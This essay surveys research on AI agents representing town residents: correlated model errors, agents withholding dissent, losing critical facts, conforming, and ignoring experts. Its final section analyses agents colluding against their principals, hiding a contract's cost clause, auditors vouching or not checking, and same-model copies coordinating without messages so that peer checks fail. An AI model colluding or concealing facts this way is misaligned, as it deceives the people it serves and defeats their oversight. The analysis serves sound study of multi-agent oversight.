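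Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind one would use as representatives. The evidence covers only multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

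### Whether mixing developers restores independence

Giving the residents representatives from different companies may only partly solve the problem, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

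The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72 percent of the pairs, about the same as the best single model. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

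When all nine models gave the same answer, it was still right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when at least one disagreed. The unanimous figure is well below the 99.98 percent expected if the models were independent, but far better than in the copying example. People also disagree on many of the pairs, so some of the "errors" were readings that a minority of people share. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent voices.

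Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voices, depending on the dataset. The comparison favors people because their own majority vote determined the correct answers, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would be counted as correct.

Models from the same developer were only a little more alike than models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the panel had only two same-developer pairs, so the comparison is based on little data. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges and found a larger difference between model families. Those judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and together they outperformed each individual judge.

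The table applies the effective-number formula to eleven representatives, using the correlations from both studies.

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective voices, one family | Effective voices, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.436 | 0.389 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

On these figures, mixing developers adds less than one independent voice. It is probably still worth doing where it's easy, especially if the alternative is eleven copies of a single model. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would raise the nine-model panel from 2.2 voices to 3.5, but does not know which kinds of model would achieve this.

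Similarity also makes one model a poor check on another. In a test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

### Open-ended answers

Representatives also write opinions and proposals, which have no correct option to converge on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models 50 times and compared the answers by cosine similarity, the measure used on Habermolt. For 79 percent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social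 media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine words.

Those numbers are less striking against a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues treat that figure as a guide to the scale, not a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, just because they shared a topic and a format. That is about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models, so Habermolt's 0.745 is also hard to interpret.

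Some convergence remains after this correction. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the metaphors for time by content, 90 percent of the answers from 43 models included a river, and the next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5 percent. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

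The evidence that models share mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share ideas. Researchers can identify shared mistakes by checking models' answers against the correct ones, but to judge whether open-ended answers are unusually similar, they would first need to know how much people's own answers vary.

### Why assigned personas may not help

A simpler approach is to keep one model and give each agent a different character. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) does this with three agents running on GPT-5.5 Chat. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. All three read the same claim and evidence, and had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim.

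The agents' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. If the average correlation were 0.7, for example, three agents would be equivalent to 1.25 independent agents. Ji then had a program rewrite the persona instructions based on the panel's failures. One new version of the skeptic improved accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, but 49 of the 120 test cases stayed wrong under every version tried.

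According to Ji, a persona mostly changes how readily an agent accepts a claim. A skeptic demands more support than an advocate does for the same claim. Personas can correct a panel that accepts too much or too little, but they don't give the agents new evidence or different knowledge. If the model misreads the cost clause in the water contract, the skeptic and the advocate will probably share that misreading when they disagree about whether the contract is good enough.

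More distinctive personas make somewhat less correlated errors. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged how similar stories were. The set with the more clearly defined perspectives had an error correlation of 0.39, against 0.46 for the other. Its members were individually less accurate, however, and the two sets' accuracy under majority voting differed by less than a percentage point.

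Instructions can also change the wording of answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, and by one measure the variety of the pooled answers nearly tripled. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Unlike these invented characters, each of the town's representatives has information from a real resident. If a resident has told her agent that the pipes under her street burst every winter, the agent has information that the plan may leave out, and its judgment of the plan becomes more independent of the other agents' judgments. If she has said only that she wants low bills, her agent has a reason to focus on the cost clause but no additional information to help interpret it.

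## How discussion among agents suppresses dissent and loses facts

Discussion can spread what individual residents know only if their representatives pass it on. In experiments, agents often keep decisive evidence to themselves, give up correct answers when others disagree, and drop important facts from one round to the next.

### The hidden-profile task

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied how groups lose facts in discussion, using a task called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives the same briefing, which favours the wrong option. Each also receives clues that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them.

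The water contract could easily be a hidden profile. Suppose the operator's plan lists three advantages and one drawback, and every point matters equally. Each of the eleven representatives has also learned three points from its principal that none of the others know, one advantage and two drawbacks. Each therefore counts four advantages and three drawbacks, and without discussion all eleven would vote to accept, having reasoned correctly from what they knew. But together they know of 14 advantages and 23 drawbacks, so the town should reject the plan.

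Groups of people often fail such tasks because they rely on information everybody already has and look for support for whatever they first preferred. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on a similar task. Five agents formed a hiring panel and chose between two candidates. Their shared briefing contained three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so their findings favoured the weaker candidate four to three. Up to three of the five had better notes, and their findings favoured the stronger candidate five to four. In each of three rounds, every agent announced a recommendation and could reveal one finding, but couldn't argue in its own words.

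### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri and colleagues also built a mathematical model of such discussions. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and each of these is either right or wrong. In every round the agent sees what the others stated. If the majority agrees with its belief, it states that belief. If the majority disagrees, there are two possibilities:

- With probability c, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer as its private belief with probability a, the internalization rate.
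- Otherwise it states its own belief. It may then reconsider, and the more of the visible statements contradict it, the more likely this is.

Agents on the majority's side also reconsider when they see dissent, which is how a minority can win converts. Let ρ be the probability that an agent reconsiders when every statement it sees contradicts its own, and r the probability that reconsidering leads it to the right answer. The net correction rate g is the rate of changes from wrong to right minus the rate of changes from right to wrong:

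g = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, for example, g is 0.6.

The hardest case is a group in which almost everyone is wrong. The table tracks 100 agents that hold the right answer in a much larger group that does not, with g = 0.6 and a = 0.5.

| | Withholding rate 0.3 | Withholding rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Those that state the majority's answer | 30 | 70 |
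| Lost because they also adopt it | −15 | −35 |
| Those that state the right answer | 70 | 30 |
| Lost because they reconsider and change their minds | −14 | −6 |
| Wrong agents that they win over | +56 | +24 |
| Correct agents afterwards | 127 | 83 |

The 70 agents that speak up persuade 56 others because many agents see each statement. Each dissenting statement gives a listener only a small chance of reconsidering, but these chances add up across all listeners to ρ, or one reconsideration per statement. Four in five reconsiderations lead to the right answer.

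In general, one round multiplies the number of correct agents by

1 − ca + (1 − c)g

The minority grows if this factor is greater than 1, which means that (1 − c)g must be greater than ca. In words, the dissent that agents voice has to correct more beliefs than withholding destroys. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = g / (g + a)

In the example, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3 the right answer spreads, and at 0.7 it dies out. (Agents react to a statement only in the next round, which makes both changes slower than in the table but leaves c* the same.)

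If agents never internalized what they said, c* would be 1. A correct minority could then survive heavy withholding, because its members would keep the right answer in private and some would voice it in each round. Above c*, a group can still end up right if enough members start out right, but it can't recover if almost all of them start out wrong.

If r is one half or less, g is zero or negative, and the group cannot recover even if everybody speaks openly. This could easily happen to representatives that share a model. If that model tends to misread the cost clause, a dissenter may persuade the others to reread it, but they will probably misread it again.

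### What nine models did

Mansuri and colleagues estimated c, a and g from the records of panels running on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the agents on a panel used the same model. They measured the gain from discussion as the share of tasks the panel's majority got right after discussion minus the share it got right before. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, panels gained less the further their withholding rate rose above their own c*.

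Compared with agents given no instruction, agents withheld less often when they were told to answer honestly and told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." They withheld more often when they were told to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and told that the team's cohesion would count in their evaluation. Panels given this second instruction also failed more often.

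To test whether withholding causes the failures, Mansuri and colleagues controlled the public statements for four models. When they replaced every statement with the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they instead published every agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. The other three models already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so publishing their private answers changed little.

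The pattern also held on two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and MedEInst. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one wrong option and so gives a solid reason to disagree. They withheld most on MedEInst, where a single altered finding changes the medical diagnosis but looks weak next to the shared case description. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, the relation was unclear. The estimated net correction rate there was negative, so the theory predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped a little.

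The mathematical model is better at ranking groups than at predicting how well each will do. It underestimates how often a group with a wrong majority recovers, because it includes only right and wrong answers, not facts. In the experiments, groups recovered when an agent revealed a clue that the others then took into account. Reconsideration rose in proportion to visible dissent in only a minority of the settings, so g should be read as a measure of overall belief change, not of the effect of dissent alone.

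### What counts as a private belief

In these experiments, an agent's "private belief" is the answer it gives when queried separately and told that no other agent will see its response. This answer may only reflect how the question was framed, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it is what the model really believes.

The withholding rate counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the round before. It therefore includes agents that saw good evidence and changed their minds, as well as agents that hid their dissent. In models that reason before answering, both the visible evidence and the agent's new private answer favored the majority in most of these rounds. Agents stated an answer that differed from their private one mainly when they ran on GPT-4o-mini or had the cohesion instruction. For most current models, then, the larger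 danger is probably that dissenters stop disagreeing even in private.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer. With three adversaries, those agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. For example, one agent answered in private that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, when the right answer is Amsterdam. In the chat, it only noted the discrepancy between the two cities and wondered what explained it.

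Mansuri's agents had to name a candidate in every round, while Huang's were chatting and could avoid the question. This probably explains only some of the difference. Huang's agents that privately had the right answer rejected the false one in 61.9 percent of their turns, so they could take a side in the chat. Those that privately had the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 percent of theirs.

Without an adversary, only 0.6 percent of the agents ended on the false answer. With one adversary the figure rose to 44.8 percent, and with three to 60.5 percent. Huang and colleagues had selected questions on which models rarely gave the false answer by themselves, so the experiment doesn't rule out mistakes that a whole group makes unprompted. Agents in larger groups gave in to the adversary only slightly less often. An agent facing the adversary alone ended on the false answer 45.6 percent of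 the time, compared with 39.3 percent for agents in a group of ten on the same questions.

Huang and colleagues' results also bear on whether agents come to believe the false claims they endorse. They compared agents that spoke first in a round and had held the right answer until then. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8 percent held the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have changed the agents' answers, or the agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering. Huang and colleagues say that only a controlled intervention could settle this.

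Answering correctly before the discussion did not protect models much either. Tencent's Hy3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each started with correct answers to 85 percent of one set of questions. After a discussion with three adversaries, Hy3 had abandoned 25 percent of its correct answers and gpt-oss-120b had abandoned 80 percent.

### Why switching reasoning off helped

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let users switch this off. Mansuri and colleagues switched it off for five models and used the lowest available setting for a sixth. All six gained more from discussion with less or no reasoning. Withholding did not change consistently, but internalization fell or stayed about the same, and net correction rose. Agents more often kept their own answer in private when the majority disagreed, so a correct minority lasted long enough to persuade others.

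Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. When a panel had shared enough evidence, reasoning models used it better than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini shared decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, despite being the weaker model. A panel's accuracy was roughly the rate at which it pooled enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which it then answered correctly. A panel that pools enough evidence in half the rounds and answers correctly in 80 percent of those will be right about 40 percent of the time.

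It's unclear how far this applies outside the experiment. The panel's task required only counting, which the models could do without reasoning. But a representative has to understand a water contract before it can say anything useful about it, so switching reasoning off could easily do more harm than good. The estimates of internalization also depend on how agents are asked for their answers. When an agent gave its public and private answers in one reply, the same round was more likely to count as withholding and less likely to count as internalization.

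### Facts that disappear between rounds

Agents can also raise a fact early on and then stop mentioning it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called DelibTrace. A language model breaks the background of an issue into short factual statements and labels a statement critical if it could change the judgment. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, another model checks which facts still appear in the agents' messages.

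The test used 710 ethical dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,044 contested questions from news articles. All the agents in a group ran on the same model and talked for three rounds. Some groups were fully connected, so every agent saw every message, while others passed messages along a chain or a tree. Before the discussion, the agents together mentioned nearly every critical fact. By the third round, about 22 to 72 percent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message. The table gives the losses in fully connected groups.

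| Model | Critical facts lost, ethics | Critical facts lost, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 28% |

The highest losses all come from GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, so the headline figure of 72 percent probably overstates the problem for current models. But losing a quarter to a third of the critical facts in three rounds is still bad, especially if the cost clause is one of them.

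Any summary leaves out some facts, and an agent may omit a fact from its last message without having forgotten it. Wan and colleagues therefore also had agents write for three rounds without seeing one another's messages. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts this way, compared with 67.8 percent in discussion. Most of the loss seems to come from responding to others, perhaps because agents use their messages to discuss points the group already shares.

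The figures for individual agents look even worse, with losses of 60.5 to 84.8 percent, but they are hard to interpret. The score is the number of facts that appear in both an agent's original notes and its message, divided by the number that appear in either. An agent that started with four facts, repeated them all and added four it had learned from others would score 50 percent. Learning new facts therefore lowers an agent's score. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they count facts across the whole group.

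The facts that survived were on average more abstract than those that disappeared. In the town, the representatives might keep saying that the plan offers reliable service at a reasonable price but stop mentioning the clause that lets the operator raise that price. The remaining statements could all be true and still give a misleading picture. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the facts that remained after three rounds, and it rated them as supporting a misleading account in 64.5 percent of the ethics cases and 58.4 percent of the news cases.

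They also tested whether discussion led to wrong judgments, using less controversial dilemmas that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. After discussion, the group was wrong in 19.2 percent of these cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups, because the single model had got every case right and they could not improve on its score. Some of the errors may also be ordinary variation between runs.

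### Falling diversity and the model's default position

DelibTrace measures how divided a group is by the entropy of its positions:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of agents holding each position, and the sum runs over the two positions, yes and no. With logarithms to base 2, an even split has an entropy of 1 and a unanimous group has an entropy of 0. If the town's representatives were divided six to five, their entropy would be 0.99, and at ten to one it would be 0.44.

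In the GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell steadily from round to round as the agents came to agree. This is worrying because they also lost the facts that would justify agreement. Falling entropy is not bad in itself, since a group that solves a hidden profile also ends with an entropy of 0. Agents told to be stubborn stayed much more divided but lost nearly as many facts as the others, so facts can be lost even without much agreement.

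Groups often converged on the position their underlying model already favoured. Wan and colleagues asked the model each question directly and compared its answer with the final majority of agents running on it. The two matched in about 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and on who could see whose messages. Unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time if both were evenly divided between yes and no, so the pull toward the model's own answer is real but moderate.

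The result is harder to apply to real representatives because the starting positions were assigned. An agent that argues "no" only because it was instructed to may abandon the role, whereas a representative has a principal whose wishes should give it a reason to keep its position. But if those wishes are described in little detail, the representative may start out close to the language model's prior, as in the model by Chen and colleagues. Discussion could then move it further in the same direction, and the town would get roughly the decision that the language model would have made without consulting any residents.

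Combining models from different developers seems to slow the loss of facts, though the evidence is thin. On the news questions, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts, while a group of three OpenAI models kept 35.7 percent. But fully connected groups that used only one model kept 32 percent with GPT-4.1, 65 percent with Gemini 3 and 72 percent with Qwen 3.5, an average of 56 percent. The mixed group may have done better mostly because it included Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, which lose fewer facts.

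### Following the majority when nothing is at stake

Agents also follow a majority when they have no argument or evidence to go on. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of up to 1,000 agents a choice between two arbitrary options. Each agent started with a random option. The agents then chose again one at a time, after seeing what all the others had chosen. The researchers did not instruct them to agree.

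The probability that an agent picked the first option closely followed this function:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The average opinion m is the share of agents favouring the first option minus the share favouring the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with the same range, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, determines how steep it is. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Of the ten models whose curves the researchers fitted, only GPT-3.5 Turbo departed clearly from the formula.

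Suppose eight of eleven agents favour the first option, so m is 5/11, or about 0.45. If β is 0, the next agent ignores them and chooses at random. If β is 1, it picks the first option 71 percent of the time, close to that option's 73 percent share of the group. If β is 3, it does so 94 percent of the time. When β is above 1, a popular option attracts more than its share of followers, so small leads grow. Complete agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.2 for eleven agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

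For most models β fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement would take impractically long.

| Model | Largest group likely to agree completely |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 (no limit found) |

These models, from 2023 and 2024, are several generations old. The more capable ones generally agreed in larger groups, but later work makes it doubtful that this trend continues with current models. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes tests of how groups can split into rival camps, each with at least a quarter of the agents, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can strengthen, create or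 reverse individual agents' preferences, depending on the model and the size of the group. According to City St George's, the London university where the study's senior author works, there is no single group size at which this happens.

The experiment shows that a thousand agents can start with random choices and end in complete agreement, although none has a reason to prefer the option they all choose. Following the majority is harmless when the options are equally good, and often sensible, as when people agree which side of the road to drive on. As the news site ScienceAlert points out, the experiment did not test whether agents can resist a majority that is wrong.

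A group of eleven representatives is well below every limit in the table. The representatives could drift into unanimity in the same way if neither the residents' wishes nor the contract gave them a clear reason to prefer either option.

### Strong peers, long arguments and ignored experts

In practice, agents also see who is speaking and what the others argue. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, ACL, 2026) studied an agent that hears its peers' views and then decides on a person's behalf. The agent's accuracy fell when more peers argued for a wrong answer, when those peers were more capable, and when they wrote longer arguments. Appeals to credibility or logic could sway it further, depending on the context.

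Listening to more capable peers is usually reasonable, so that effect alone does not prove bad judgment. Being swayed by length is harder to defend, since a longer argument is not more likely to be true. In Anthis and colleagues' budget deliberations, where there was no correct answer, longer messages also gave agents more influence. Ko's results suggest that wordy peers can also make a representative's decisions less accurate.

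Being open to influence would help agents if they deferred to the right member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested whether they do. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. Some tasks came from research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. In these tasks, the researchers gave one agent the expert's knowledge. Other tasks came from standard AI tests, where some models on a team were better at a given question than others.

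On the AI tests, teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their best member. These gaps are relative, so a team that answered 60 percent of the questions correctly when its best member answered 80 percent would have a gap of 25 percent. Telling the agents who the expert was did not close the gap, even with instructions that the researchers had optimised to encourage deference. The agents had more trouble using expertise than finding it.

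Pappu and colleagues call the cause integrative compromise. The agents looked for a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's, and teams that compromised more did worse. Suppose the resident who knows the waterworks best is an engineer. The engineer's representative says the main pump will fail in two years, while all the others guess ten. In a group of four, the average estimate is eight years. In the group of eleven, it is more than nine, so the engineer's knowledge has almost no effect. Pappu and colleagues likewise found that larger teams did worse.

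In earlier studies, human teams reliably did as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the agents' habit may come partly from training that rewards agreeableness. Their survival-task experiments used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, but the teams in the AI tests used newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The habit also limited the harm from sabotage. When one agent in Pappu's teams was instructed to sabotage the team, performance barely fell, because the others diluted its contributions along with everyone else's. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that a single adversary led 44.8 percent of the other agents to a false answer. The difference may be partly due to how each study measured the damage. Pappu's teams took a majority vote at the end, and a group can still vote for the right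 answer when 45 percent of its members hold a false one.

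## When agents gain by colluding against the people they serve

Unlike agents that share a mistake or give way to a majority, colluding agents gain from the harm they do, so they may work around a remedy that would fix an honest mistake. For example, clearer wording would help if the town's representatives had misread the cost clause, but if they want the contract signed whatever it contains, they will leave the clearer wording out of their summaries too.

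### Intentions, messages and outcomes

People can judge collusion by what the agents intend, by what they write to one another, or by what happens to their principals.

If collusion is defined by intention, it includes any agents that aim to benefit at their principals' expense, even if they fail. This definition leaves out simple pricing programs, and nobody can observe a language model's intentions directly. Collusion can also be defined by communication, as agents agreeing on such a plan in their messages. An auditor can check for an agreement by reading the logs, but will miss agents that use coded messages or coordinate without sending messages.

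Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a system for auditing groups of agents, define collusion by its outcome. They ask how much worse a group does once two or more of its members coordinate their choices:

regret = F(best joint choice) − F(joint choice with the coalition's changes)

F measures how well a choice serves the objective people gave the group. The coalition counts as collusive if the regret reaches a positive threshold.

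Since the best choice is often unknown, Nakamura and colleagues in practice compare the result with the same system's result when nobody colludes. Suppose the best possible contract is worth 100 to the residents, honest representatives usually obtain one worth 90, and a suspected coalition obtains one worth 60. The regret is 40 against the best contract and 30 against the usual one. The second figure is fairer because ordinary mistakes account for the other 10. This comparison isn't possible if the representatives always collude, since there are no honest results to compare with.

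| What happens | Collusion by intention? | By communication? | By outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives agree to hide the cost clause, and do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They agree to hide it, then report it | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Each hides it without a word, counting on the others to do the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pricing programs learn to keep prices high | No | No | Yes |
| All misread the clause | No | No | Yes against the best result, no against their usual one |

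The second row resembles what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", in which agents write plans to collude but often choose ordinary actions. The researchers therefore judge messages and actions separately. Measuring outcomes is probably the best way for the residents to detect a loss, since it works whatever the cause, but they would need other evidence to choose a remedy.

Agents can also be partly loyal. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on a hidden objective:

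agent's objective = (1 − λ) × people's objective + λ × hidden objective

Suppose renegotiating the water contract scores 10 on the residents' objective and 0 on the hidden one, while signing it now scores 4 and 10. A representative prefers to sign if λ is above 0.375. Below 0.375, it acts as a loyal representative would despite having a hidden objective, so only the definition by intention could count it as colluding. Auditors use λ to describe how the agent behaves; the agent does not calculate it. Nakamura and colleagues call it unprompted collusion when a group acts as though λ were above zero even though nobody gave it a hidden objective.

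### The inspector and the worker

Economists studied collusion against a principal long before AI representatives existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in 1986, examines organisations with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and a worker. One example is a restaurant with an owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

In his main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal cannot base pay on their true quality. An inspector examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. This works well if the principal can see every payment. He pays the inspector a fixed wage, which leaves the inspector no reason to lie, and cuts the worker's pay when the report is bad.

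A secret payment between the worker and the inspector ruins the arrangement. Suppose the inspector finds five faulty pieces, each of which would cost the worker £20. If he reports none, the worker keeps £100 and can give him half. Each gains £50, and the principal pays full price for faulty work. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case, where the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived, the inspector is useless and the principal would not hire one.

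The principal can do better if he later observes something related to quality, such as how many pieces customers return. He can then tie the inspector's pay to returns, so that covering for the worker costs the inspector money.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to be something other than money. Long relationships help people keep such bargains. He thought this could explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants between posts, and rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to bargain with. His direct evidence, some of which he called "casual empiricism", was thinner. It included the sociologist Michel Crozier's finding that foremen in French state organisations mostly sided with their workers.

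The town would face the same problem if it hired an AI auditor to check the representatives' summaries. The auditor and the representatives could collude without exchanging money, by vouching for each other's work.

The auditor might also not look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost, but that they are otherwise a real danger. They are probably also harder to detect than a false report, because an auditor that never opened the contract has made no false statement about the cost clause.

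### Colluders with secrets from each other

Agents who want to collude may not trust each other enough to agree on how. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies agents who can make side deals but who each have private information. Two contractors who want to rig a bid, for example, have to divide the profit, and each has a reason to exaggerate its costs to the other. They may therefore fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both. The principal can use this to write a collusion-proof contract, which the contractors cannot improve on with any side deal they are able to reach.

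Preventing collusion can require accepting a less efficient decision. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, consider a public good, such as water pipes that a whole town shares. They assume that people's private information is correlated, as it would be if neighbours with old pipes tended to place a similar value on new ones. Without collusion, the town could check one neighbour's report against another's and reach the efficient decision. If the neighbours can agree on what to report, this check becomes much less effective, and the best contract that is collusion-proof by the paper's definition falls short of the efficient decision. But no other contract would do better once people can collude.

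Copies of one language model are a hard case for this approach. Apart from what their principals have told them, they have little private information, so they have less to bargain over than two contractors do. Their reports also agree so often that comparing them reveals little.

### When a cartel holds together

Colluders cannot take each other to court for breaking a secret agreement, but they can threaten to stop cooperating. The standard theory of cartels shows when that threat is enough to deter defection. A member gets C in each round of collusion. If it breaks the agreement, it gets D in that round and N in every later round, because the others then stop cooperating. The member weights next round's payoff by d, between 0 and 1, relative to this round's. A member has a low d if it is impatient or expects the rounds to end soon.

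Colluding forever is worth C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − d). Defecting is worth D + dN / (1 − d). Colluding is at least as good if

d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

Suppose a representative scores 3 points for each contract the group quietly pushes through, 5 for exposing the scheme to its principal, and 1 for each contract after the others have shut it out. The threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5.

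| Weight on the next round | Value of colluding forever | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | Collude |

If the town holds a single vote and then dismisses the representatives, d is zero and the cartel collapses. The cartel is also weaker when members can hide their actions from each other. If the others take one round longer to notice a defection, the defector collects 5 points twice, and the threshold for d rises to about 0.71.

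Secrecy does not always prevent collusion, however. Chan and Zhang (2012), in *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring*, describe how a cartel may enforce its agreement without observing any of the firms' prices, sales or costs. Also, even when the condition on d holds and a cartel could last, its members still have to find a way to form one.

### When the agents share one objective

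The cartel condition assumes that each member wants something for itself. Suppose instead that all eleven representatives want the contract signed and don't care which of them gets the credit. Keeping quiet about the cost clause is worth 3 to each of them. Exposing it is worth only 1, because the residents would probably reject the contract, and a future without signed contracts is worth 0.

D is now smaller than C, and the threshold is (1 − 3) / (1 − 0), or −2. Every possible d is above that, so the representatives will collude even if there is only one vote. No one gains by defecting, so the group needs no bribes or threats to hold it together.

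The representatives still need to coordinate. Suppose there are two plausible ways to justify the contract, and the residents will become suspicious unless all eleven representatives give the same one. If each picks at random, they will all match about once in a thousand attempts. If they all run on a model that picks the first justification 99 percent of the time, they will all give that one in about 90 percent of attempts, without exchanging any messages.

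Remedies that rely on rivalry between agents fail against such a group. A bonus for exposing the clause tempts only an agent that wants the bonus more than it wants the agreement signed. The threat of replacement has little effect if the replacement would pursue the same objective. If the town asks one representative to check another's summary, the checker will approve it. Adding a twelfth representative of the same kind only adds another vote for the agreement.

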